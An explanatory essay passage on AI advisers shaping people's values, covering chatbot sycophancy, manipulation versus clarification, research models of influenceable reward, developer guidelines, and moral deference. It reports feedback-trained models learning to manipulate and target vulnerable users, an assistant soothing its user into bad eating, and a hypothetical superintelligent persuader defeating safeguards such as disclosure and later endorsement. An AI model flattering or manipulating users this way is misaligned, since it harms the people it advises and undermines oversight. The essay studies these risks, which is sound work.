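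Counting how often a chatbot disagrees won't reliably reveal flattery. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who says "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply that they did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the person but still tells them what they hoped to hear. If the daughter said she felt selfish, a chatbot could reassure her in the same way. Her relief might feel like self-understanding, even though she hadn't yet asked whether her guilt was a reason to stay.

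The more often an adviser agrees with people who are wrong about their values, the weaker its agreement is as evidence that someone is right. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that career is her deepest value, and her adviser agrees with 90% of people who describe their values correctly and 85% of people who don't. After it agrees with her, she should raise her estimate only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.85), or about 51%. If the adviser instead agreed with only 30% of the people who are wrong, she should raise it to 75%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that there is already a fact about what she values most. If there isn't, repeated agreement could help settle the question before she has properly considered it.

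An adviser who always disapproved, like the critical chatbots in the experiments, would be just as uninformative. Agreement can also be good advice. If the daughter's relatives had spent years telling her that ambition was shameful, she might need encouragement before she could consider the job fairly.

### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

Companies have had some success in reducing sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues cite a BBC report that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after it made the chatbot "dangerously" sycophantic. Withdrawing an update only restores the previous level of flattery. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared. Its summary gives no figures for the decline.

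Over roughly the same period, from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe distortion potential became more common in the conversations that Claude users rated. Both trends could be real. Users may have brought more personal problems to Claude or become more willing to confide in it, and the mix of people who left ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic considers reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient", because a model that doesn't flatter people can still give a verdict to anyone who asks for one. It also wants safeguards that can detect patterns across many conversations, and better education for users.

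The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that two simple remedies, a more machine-like tone and a label saying that the advice comes from AI, would do little. The researchers recommend testing models for sycophancy before release and training them for people's long-term benefit as well as immediate satisfaction, but they did not test either measure.

Developers could train for longer-term benefit by asking people to rate advice weeks later. Users who regretted what they had done gave low ratings, which suggests that this would catch some bad advice that had pleased people at the time. It would probably work less well for false beliefs. If a chatbot had wrongly assured the daughter that her father was happy with his carer, she might still be grateful for the advice weeks later.

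## How can a person tell clarification from steering?

Suppose the daughter talks to an adviser for a month, starting out sure that she should stay and ending up sure that she should go. The adviser may have clarified her view by pointing out a fact, an implication or a perspective that she had missed and can now check for herself. Or it may have steered her, changing her judgement by means that she did not choose or would not accept if she saw them. The same message can do either. Playing her a recording of her father's bad night clarifies her view if she has forgotten how hard those nights are, but it steers her if the adviser also has recordings of forty good nights and plays only this one, late in the evening when she is worn out.

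### Asking her afterwards

An obvious test is to ask the person a year later whether she is glad her view changed. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note about AI tools for making better decisions, uses later endorsement as its main standard. For example, one proposed news feed would ask people after a few days which items had been worthwhile.

If a person regrets a change in her values, something probably went wrong. Her approval is much weaker evidence that the change was sound, because people also approve after successful manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about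 her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, but she is truly content and endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified by it.

Waiting longer before asking would filter out passing moods, but it wouldn't help with Alice, who might still approve ten years later. Approval is evidence of clarification only if clarification produces it more often than manipulation does, and skilled manipulation can produce it almost as often.

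### Asking her beforehand

The daughter's approval is more informative if she gives it before the conversations start, because they can't yet have influenced it. But if she approves only changes in directions she already favours, the adviser can never persuade her to go, even if her reason for staying is a mistake. Someone brought up to despise his neighbours could use the same rule to refuse a conversation that would end his contempt for them.

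She does better if she approves a method. Jurors agree to hear both sides before they know which one will convince them. Similarly, she could tell the adviser to show her whatever she is missing but never to raise the subject just after her father has phoned. But she can't foresee every method, and "Help me think this through" is too vague to count as consent to flattery or carefully timed messages. Her idea of a fair method may also come from earlier steering. If her relatives taught her that anyone who questions family duty is trying to lead her astray, she might rule out arguments she needs to hear.

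An instruction given in advance can also conflict with a later one. Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests, then asked it to ignore that instruction. Holding her to the first instruction seems reasonable if she still wants to eat well, but less so if she has thought carefully and decided she would rather enjoy her food.

### Looking at how the change came about

A third test is whether the person accepts how their view changed once they have seen the process. The philosopher John Christman defended a similar idea in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, he held that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. He added that the lack of resistance must not come from something that inhibits self-reflection, and that the person's reflection must be minimally rational and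 free of self-deception. This fills a gap in Frankfurt's theory, which considers only how a person's desires fit together now. Under that theory, a craving could count as the person's own even if somebody had implanted it along with a second-order volition to act on it.

Suppose the daughter reads a record of her month with the adviser. She doesn't mind that in the first week it told her how people in her father's condition usually do with paid carers. But she objects to what it did in the second week, when it inferred from her typing that she was exhausted and chose that evening to ask whether she ever felt trapped. She can now set aside whatever thoughts and feelings that question prompted and see whether her other reasons still support going.

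But the adviser has already changed the person reading the record. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) has a well-known example. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares about many other things. Their dean secretly has brainwashers give Beth values like Ann's. When Beth examines her new values, she endorses them. If she learned what the dean had done, she might not mind, since she now cares so much about her work.

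Christman can reply that Beth would have resisted if she had watched the change happening. That reply works for a sudden change but less well for a gradual one. If an adviser changes the daughter slightly every day, by the third week she may already see nothing wrong with its methods, and so not resist them.

Mele argues that the brainwashers undermined Beth's autonomy, whether or not she approves, because they bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she could not shed. An outsider could in principle check whether this had happened. It is harder to say what counts as bypassing in ordinary conversation, where charm, repetition and a moving story can affect people before they have examined any reasons.

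The best version of the test seems to be showing the record to the person as they were before the change. The daughter can approximate this by writing down, before she starts, which methods she would object to, and later asking a friend to compare the record with her list.

### Trying other advisers and another order

She could also check whether she would still hold her new view after talking to a different adviser or hearing the arguments in a different order. If she reaches it only when she hears the case for going before the other arguments, as in the toy model of order-dependence, she has a reason to distrust it.

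Stability is weaker evidence when the advisers have similar faults. If three advisers each wrongly favour the job in 20% of cases like hers, and their mistakes are independent, all three will do so in only 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If their mistakes have a single cause, the figure could be as high as 20%. Shared causes are a realistic worry, since chatbots from different companies have shown similar leanings.

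Instability doesn't prove that anyone steered her, either. If her values are under-defined, two honest advisers could lead her to different conclusions.

### A model of changing values

Carroll and colleagues analyse the problem mathematically. Researchers often model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process, which has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function that scores each step. That function normally stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions:

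> T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)
>
> R_θ(state, action, next state)

T gives the probability that an action leads to a particular new situation and θ. R_θ is the score someone in cognitive state θ would give the step. One step can therefore have several scores, depending on which θ the system uses. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach.

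In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rather never see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. After three exposures the total is +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

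| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Allows any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in their starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have reached without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve on that |
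| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their values unchanged | Often allows the AI to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Can still reward influence, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen set of values, such as idealised ones | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

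Initial reward can also go wrong in a less obvious way, even though it may look like the safest choice for the daughter. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that follows his initial values will push him to become one, although he will hate the life once he has it.

They suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Forethought's standard of later endorsement has the same weakness.

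In this model, an AI influences a person whenever their values develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing, so both clarification and steering count as influence. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people can react differently to a case when the story changes but the mathematics doesn't. If Bob's first exposure were a tedious piano lesson and the later ones brought the pleasure of playing, the same numbers would fit a case of good teaching.

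In a follow-up, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify and target them while behaving well with everybody else. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real people encounter such manipulation. It does suggest that an adviser's good behaviour with most users would not be enough to reassure the daughter.

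### Why scores alone are not enough

Here is an illustration with invented scores. They rate how well the daughter's life goes, from 0 to 10, by her present values and by the values she would have later:

| | By her present values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 6 | 6, because her values stay the same |
| Change A | 3 | 9 |
| Change B | 4 | 8 |

In both A and B, she takes the job and comes to care more about her work. In A, the adviser causes this with flattery and messages timed for her worst evenings. In B, it introduces her to three women who faced a similar choice, one of whom stayed, and she spends several weekends in the new city before deciding. If she saw in advance how each change would happen, she would welcome B and reject A.

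Scoring by her later values favours A, with 9 against 8 and 6. Scoring by her present values blocks both changes, since each falls below 6. A compromise doesn't help. If w is the weight on her later values, the scores are:

> A = 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w
>
> B = 4(1 − w) + 8w = 4 + 4w
>
> No influence = 6

The option of no influence ranks first when w is below ½, and A ranks first when w is above ½. At exactly ½, all three options score 6. So no weighting puts B alone in first place, although B is the only change she would accept. Other numbers could favour B, but only by luck, because the scores contain no information about how either change happened.

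The adviser could first rule out any change whose process she would reject. That leaves two options, B and no influence. Judged by her present values, she still prefers no influence, but by her later values she would prefer B, so her accepting the process makes B permissible but doesn't show that she should choose it. She would have to decide whether to spend those weekends in the city, knowing that they might change her.

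Comparing the scores also means assuming that a 9 judged by one set of values is better than a 6 judged by another. An adviser could raise her later score just by making her easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express a person's wishes about influence only indirectly. They suggest that letting reward functions score the change from one reward function to another might help. This would resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires, since the daughter could give a low score to becoming someone who no longer misses her father, however happy that person would be.

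### What developers tell their models

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. On moral questions such as euthanasia, a model should by default describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, though users can change this. It should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for how its models behave.

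Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of rules. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* allowed Claude to change people's beliefs and actions through evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest, provided those appeals are accurate and relevant. It defined manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", which is close to Mele's idea. Its definition of deception included a version of the disclosure test, because it covered false beliefs that a person would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Claude was also meant to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

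OpenAI wants its models to support people's explorations without trying to influence their conclusions. Taken literally, this would stop an adviser from telling the daughter a fact in order to change her mind, even if the fact ought to change it. Anthropic's rule fits clarification better because it allows influence through good reasons. But it leaves the model to judge which appeals to emotion are relevant. Reminding the daughter how her father looked when she last left might be an accurate and relevant appeal or emotional pressure.

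Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Banning a model from pursuing an agenda also does little to prevent an unintended leaning. Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots not to advocate any value, but people's priorities still shifted.

### Why no adviser is fully neutral

In one of OpenAI's examples, a person asks whether to break up with their partner. The recommended reply leaves the decision to them but invites them to think back to when things started to change. This seems sensible, but it directs their attention to what may have gone wrong. Asking "What would you miss about him?" would direct it to what they value in the relationship. Neither question makes a false claim or gives a verdict, but the adviser has to choose which to ask first.

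The daughter's adviser has many more choices like this. If ten points bear on her decision and the first reply has room for three, the adviser can choose and order those three in 10 × 9 × 8, or 720, ways. All 720 replies could be accurate. Choosing one at random would keep the adviser's intentions from biasing the reply, but whichever reply the daughter read would still affect what she thought about next.

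Rules for balance depend on judgements too. OpenAI tells its models to give each position attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and the evidence for it. That works fairly well for the causes of a disease, but it is less clear how to apply it to what children owe their parents, because acceptance varies between countries and between generations of one family. Giving every view equal space would avoid counting supporters, but someone would still have to decide which views to include and where one view ends and another begins.

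Anthropic recognises that a model has to choose what to emphasise. In one of its examples, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not simply say that nothing could have helped, but it can point out that hindsight brings a clarity the owner lacked at the time. Anthropic also forbids selective emphasis that creates a false impression. The pet example is consistent with this rule, because a kind emphasis can still leave the owner with an accurate picture of what happened. The rule is harder to apply to the daughter's values. If she has not yet settled how she ranks family and career, there is no accurate ranking to compare with the impression the adviser gives her.

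An adviser can still avoid having an agenda, and it can tell her where it started and what it left out. She can also check for steering by describing her situation in two separate chats, once as someone inclined to take the job and once as someone inclined to stay. If the adviser recommends the job both times, it may be biased toward going, or the reasons for going may be stronger. If it agrees with her both times, it is probably flattering her.

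### Matching safeguards to failures

Different safeguards work against different failures:

| What can go wrong | Safeguard | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser has a slant | Several advisers with stated commitments | They share a slant that none of them states |
| The first argument has too much effect | Reversed order | She can't forget what she has already heard |
| She decides while tired or upset | Delay | The effect outlasts the delay, or the offer expires |
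| The adviser hides its aims, or leaves things out | Disclosure | The disclosure is also selective |
| She becomes dependent or feels pressure to continue | Easy exit | She no longer wants to leave |

An adviser that openly states its commitment is easier to discount than one that claims to be neutral. The daughter could ask one chatbot to argue as someone who puts family duty first and another as someone who thinks adults should live their own lives. OpenAI's rules generally allow users to request arguments from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Forethought proposes evaluations that would help people find which AI systems most reliably avoid bias, sycophancy and manipulation. Such evaluations would help with a slant that every available adviser shares, which she could hardly detect by comparing their answers.

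Reversing the order is easier for a chatbot than for her, because it can start a new conversation with no memory of the last one. She could instead ask for both cases in writing and read them side by side before forming a view, or return to the question weeks later and start with the other side.

Some of Forethought's tools have a delay built in. Its "guardian angel" would watch a person's messages and documents for signs of hurry or fatigue. If the person were about to act against their stated values, it would ask a few questions and offer to postpone the action or have someone else check it. This could stop the daughter from accepting the job at midnight after an argument with her brother. It would help less against a month of gradual persuasion, especially since some of the shifts in the experiments lasted at least two weeks. If the adviser had already changed her stated values, the tool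 might even protect the new ones by questioning actions that conflict with them.

Forethought's "reflection scaffolding" comes closer to the help she is looking for. This AI coach would do most of its thinking off-screen, let the user do most of the talking, and help them separate what they want from what they think they should want. Forethought even suggests designing a tool for people deciding whether to take a job in another city. The coach would build a psychological map of the user and, with permission, could use video to detect their emotional reactions.

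A coach could use that map to notice when the daughter needs a break, or to manipulate her when she is least able to resist. Forethought calls related tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels", and wants the map encrypted and stored locally. Encryption would protect it from outsiders but not from the coach. The daughter would therefore need to know what the coach had recorded about her and why it spoke up when it did, as well as where its facts came from.

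Easy exit lets a person stop at any time without losing anything she needs and take her records to another adviser. It protects her only if she wants to leave, and Alice was content and would have stayed. A break arranged in advance works better because it doesn't depend on how the person feels later. The daughter could agree at the start to spend the third week without the adviser and to explain her reasons to a friend who has never used it.

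### Facing a superintelligent persuader

Nobody can test these safeguards on a superintelligence yet, so we can only reason about what one could do. Suppose the daughter's adviser could predict her reactions almost perfectly and was trying to get her to take the job.

Her later endorsement would be worthless as a check, because the adviser could aim for a change that she would endorse. Disclosure would fail if the adviser wrote it, because the adviser could choose methods that sound acceptable in a summary, or bury the important step in a ten-thousand-page record. Even her approval in advance would be unreliable if the adviser helped her list the acceptable methods.

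Reversing the order of the arguments would remove one advantage, but the adviser could look for arguments that persuade her in either order. A delay would let her rest and stop the adviser from renewing its influence. But if the adviser could predict what she would think about during a month alone, it could choose an idea that she would come to like more in that time.

Other advisers would protect the daughter only if they were independent of the first one and roughly as capable. A weaker system might not recognise a manipulative argument, or might find it convincing too. She could also carry the first adviser's influence to the next without realising it, by describing her problem in the terms the first had taught her.

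The strongest safeguards are limits that other people set before the conversation starts and that she can't remove, even if the adviser persuades her to. They could include a cap on how long it talks to her, a ban on it starting conversations, or no access to her psychological map. Evidence from present systems modestly supports such limits. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write short replies at human speed. But a superintelligence might need only a few sentences, and the people who enforce the limits would also be vulnerable if they talked to it.

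A much stricter limit would let the adviser answer only twenty yes-or-no questions that the daughter had written beforehand. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, or about a million, so a dishonest adviser would still have many to choose from. If someone else could check that every answer was true, the adviser would have almost no room to steer her. But she would have to know which questions to ask, and she had partly hoped the adviser would raise ones she hadn't thought of.

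## What is lost if people let an adviser do their moral thinking?

Suppose the daughter's adviser is honest, has no agenda and is usually right. She could save herself a lot of worry by asking it whether she may leave her father and doing what it says. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means adopting a moral judgement because an adviser holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. Few people would object if she deferred to a cardiologist in the same way about her father's heart.

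### Why moral testimony seems different

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses an example from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers find this troubling, and according to *A plea for moral deference*, they have called such deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". But no one would object if Eleanor took the same friend's word on a factual question, such as how much protein lentils contain.

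Hills's explanation, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. As *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises her view, this consists of the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't say why, so she can't work out whether eating oysters is wrong too. Hills's later survey, *Moral Testimony* (2013), also considers whether trusting moral testimony damages a person's character.

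Another explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify, a difficulty Sarah McGrath has explored. It resembles Sextus Empiricus's objection to moral advice. People can compare a weather forecast with the weather, but they have no such independent check on a moral verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* interprets both McGrath's 2009 paper on the puzzle and Hills's paper as arguing that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

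Sliwa denies that moral testimony is a special problem. She points to ordinary cases, such as a journalist about to travel to a conflict zone who can't decide whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying. It seems sensible for her to ask a friend whose judgement she trusts. Sliwa thinks the troubling cases are troubling for other reasons. For example, it is troubling that a man who sees a child drowning would need to phone a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit.

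The puzzle also matters to the dispute over moral realism. McGrath argued in 2011 that if there are deep moral facts that aren't obvious, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring to a geographer. If it does seem odd, realists need to explain why. Sliwa replies that the more sophisticated anti-realists have no ready explanation either.

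### An adviser with an excellent record

Hills's complaint applies even when the adviser is right, so an excellent record does not answer it. If the adviser tells the daughter that she may go, and her father's carer resigns a month later, she won't know whether she must come back. But she need not ignore the advice. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that people would understand more by disregarding it. That seems right, especially if the employer wants an answer by Friday, because she can act on the advice now and keep looking for the reasons.

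The difficulty about experts is harder to set aside, because someone has to decide what counts as a success. If the daughter judges the adviser's answers herself, and it agrees with her in 98 of 100 easy cases, she learns only that it is reliable where she didn't need it. A better test would use cases in which they disagreed. If she reconsidered 20 of these without its help and came to agree with it in 16, that would be some evidence that it notices things she misses. The evidence would be weaker if the adviser had argued with her in the meantime, since a skilled persuader could get the same result even when it was wrong.

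An adviser's good record strengthens Sliwa's argument the most. She gives two reasons for taking moral advice: a person's own judgement may be biased, and someone else may be better at a particular moral distinction. Both apply to the daughter. She may know that she is biased but not how far to correct for it, so she may overcorrect and condemn herself for a decent plan. She may also have seen only one family in her position, whereas an adviser could draw on accounts of thousands. Sliwa compares learning to apply a moral concept to learning to read X-rays, which takes practice on many cases.

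In most of Sliwa's examples, the person already accepts that unfairness, lying and bullying are wrong, and the question is whether something counts as one of them. "Would this count as abandoning him?" is a similar question, and a good adviser might well answer it better than the daughter. "Should my work or my father come first?" may be different, because her values may be under-defined on that point. If they are, there is no fact about them for the adviser to know, and its record of correct answers to other questions gives it no authority on this one.

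### Does moral skill fade without practice?

Deferring to an adviser once might do little harm, but doing so habitually could do more. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that people acquire moral skills through repeated practice, so they could lose these skills if technology took over the practice. In *Rage against the authority machines* (2024), Landes, Voinea and Uszkai apply this worry to AI advisers. Lara and Deckers feared that people who only receive answers would not improve, and if Vallor is right, such people might even get worse.

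Counting right answers doesn't fully capture what is at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the daughter judges rightly 70% of the time and her adviser 90%. After years of deferring, her own accuracy falls to 50%, and the adviser is unavailable for one decision in ten. She would still get more decisions right than she did alone:

> 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

Vallor's objection therefore depends on moral skill being valuable in itself, unlike the skill of reading a map. She wrote that people who could not act justly and compassionately without machines would be "diminished as creatures". The sum also leaves out a practical harm. The daughter would become worse at noticing the 10% of cases in which the adviser was wrong, and some of those might be the most important ones.

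The usual reply is that an adviser can train judgement as well as replace it. A junior doctor who asks a supervisor about a difficult X-ray gets an answer and also learns how to read the next one. Sliwa thinks moral advice can work like this even when the person takes a friend's word for it. Someone who can't tell when her emails sound rude may learn to tell by relying on a friend who can. Answering questions could train a person more directly, since she has to produce the reasons herself. The Socratic assistant is meant to train people in this way.

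Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw their evidence from outside morality. As evidence of deskilling, they cite Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), who found that habitual use of GPS harmed people's spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They also cite research showing that professional Go players improved after seeing how AI systems played. The difference may depend on what people want from the tool. Go players had good reason to study the AI's moves, whereas most drivers just want to arrive. Finding out which pattern moral advice follows would take a long experiment. Researchers could give some people an adviser that issues verdicts and others one that asks questions, then take both away after a year and compare how the groups handle new dilemmas.

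### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want designers to build AI advisers that prompt users to reason for themselves. They distinguish two ways of learning from someone. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she has deferred to him. If he points at the window and she looks, she has seen it for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" gives moral advice for users to accept at face value, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about, and they reach the conclusion by their own reasoning.

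Unlike deference, inspiration doesn't require a trustworthy source. Rahij always teases Sonja, a biologist, that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over a draft, and she finds a real mistake. A chatbot's remark could help the daughter in the same way even if the chatbot had no moral expertise. Deference can teach people more, including things they could never check, but what they learn is only as reliable as the authority they defer to.

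The three philosophers rank the existing proposals on this basis:

| Kind of adviser | Proposals | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the moral decisions for people | Gips (1995), Dietrich (2001) | The purest authority machine |
| Gives advice based on values the user has entered or chosen | Savulescu and Maslen's moral AI; the artificial moral advisor | Still an authority machine, though the user does more |
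| Questions users or describes them to themselves | The Socratic assistant; iSAGE | An inspiration machine |

Dietrich went furthest, arguing that machines would become so much better morally than people that they should eventually replace them.

The ranking seems right at the top of the table but less certain further down. Giubilini and Savulescu expected the artificial moral advisor's surprising verdicts to make people reflect, and a user could follow iSAGE's personal advice without reflecting on it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai themselves say that the user's attitude matters as much as the form of the output. The daughter could easily hear the question "Are you sure you want to leave him?" as a ruling. Landes and colleagues also admit that an inspiration machine must be credible enough for people to take it seriously, but not so credible that they stop thinking.

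They define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, but their case against authority machines rests largely on understanding. The daughter could understand exactly why she owes her father company and still not want to give it. An adviser can also steer people who see things for themselves, because it chooses what to show them.

### Do people defer or weigh the reasons?

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), a University of Kent team, tested how people use moral advice. They ran three studies with British participants on everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one dilemma, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic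 one).

In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice for each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author did not significantly change this effect, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

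The second study tested whether people would be less swayed by an adviser that had given them nonsense. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. Half got useful replies, and the rest got nonsense, such as a recommendation of daily interpretive dance for someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Everyone then read sensible advice about the original dilemma and answered it again. Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average, and the quality of the chatbot's earlier replies had no detectable effect on how far the advice moved them.

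So people weren't deferring to a source because it had earned their trust. They might have been weighing its reasons, which the third study tested with 663 people. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, but it gave sensible reasons, absurd reasons or none. When it gave none, it restated the dilemma to fill the space. One absurd reason was that laptops become sentient and resent a low price.

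| What came with the recommendation | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|
| Sensible reasons | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | 6.9 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | 6.9 points less selfish |

The first figure is derived from the paper's average for the first two groups combined. The difference between those groups was not statistically significant, so Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people defer whenever advice "seems good enough" and stop only when something is obviously wrong with it. Most participants, however, said that the chatbot hadn't affected their answers, and those who got sensible reasons reported more rethinking than those who got none.

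The study gives good evidence that people move towards an adviser's view even when the adviser tells them very little. It gives weaker evidence that reasons add nothing, because a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of three points. A bare recommendation might also prompt people to think of reasons themselves. Someone told to sell the laptop online can think of the extra $100 without help, and may then give it more weight than before. Researchers could distinguish this from deference by asking people to explain their new answers, or by giving them a new dilemma that depends on the same reason.

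Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, got a similar result with 1,269 people, who accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without. The same was true when participants thought the advice came from a human moral adviser, so this may be how people treat moral advice in general. Distrust of AI doesn't seem to stop its advice from influencing people. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to shift towards the AI's advice.

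### When people see how good the advice is

Such distrust may not last. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 imitate the style of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah and answer 20 letters from his *New York Times* column, "The Ethicist". In a pilot study, ethics scholars and clergy, business students and members of the public judged GPT-4's answers and Appiah's without knowing who wrote which. They rated the two about equally useful, and picked GPT-4's answer 57% of the time when they had to choose.

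The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups:

| What people saw | Share of choices favouring the human expert |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 46.3% |

Part of the large first drop may come from a change in the question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The first group said whom they would rather get advice from, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. The smaller difference between the last two groups is easier to interpret because only the labels differed. Naming the sources lowered the share of people choosing the AI's advice by about seven percentage points.

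In four of the dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after reading its answer. Appiah had given clear instructions in these cases, while the AI had been more abstract. People may therefore prefer an authority machine to an inspiration machine, at least on lighter questions such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear.

When the researchers wrote to Appiah, he attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication. If he is right, widespread deference would carry a risk that one person's deference does not, because most people would take their views from the same average and fewer of them would notice when it was wrong. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because communities correct their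 mistakes partly through members who question the authorities. Someone who always defers benefits from this questioning without contributing to it.

### Can a borrowed value become one's own?

Suppose the daughter defers when the adviser tells her that being with her father in his last years matters more than the job, and she turns the offer down without really understanding why it does. If she then learned that the adviser had a serious fault, she would have no reason left for her belief.

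After a year at home, she might have several. She has noticed that her father is ashamed when strangers wash him but not when she does, and that he tells her things about her mother that he has never told anyone. When he goes into hospital, with nurses day and night, she can work out for herself that he still needs her company but not her care. She now has the abilities Hills describes, and learning that the adviser was faulty wouldn't shake her confidence. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. The daughter's case supports the objection, since no explanation on the evening of the offer could have taught her everything she learned that year.

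People first learn most of their values from parents and teachers, long before they can defend them, yet those values can still become their own. The same can happen when an adult defers to an adviser, if she goes on to examine what she has accepted. If she doesn't, she might be dutiful and resentful a year later, unable to give any reason for staying except that the adviser told her to.

Her reasons are harder to judge if she found them because she needed to justify her choice. She gave up the job, so she has a strong motive to believe that it was worth it. One check is whether she can still see the case for taking the job. If a friend with a similar offer and a healthier father asked her advice, and she insisted that every good daughter stays, she would probably be defending her own sacrifice.

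Even if her reasons are honest, they might not show whether she discovered this value or grew into it. If the adviser had told her to go, a year of work she loved might have given her equally good reasons for putting work first, so the adviser's verdict would have determined which value she came to understand.

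## Should humanity base its largest choices on extended reflection?

If the daughter takes the job and regrets it, she can come home, though she can't get back the lost time with her father. Humanity may face choices that are much harder to reverse, such as building a superintelligence or settling other star systems. Several writers have proposed that people should first work out what they value, or have AI systems do it for them. It is doubtful that even one person's reflection would lead to a single answer, and these proposals need billions of people to reach conclusions compatible enough to act on.

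### Coherent extrapolated volition

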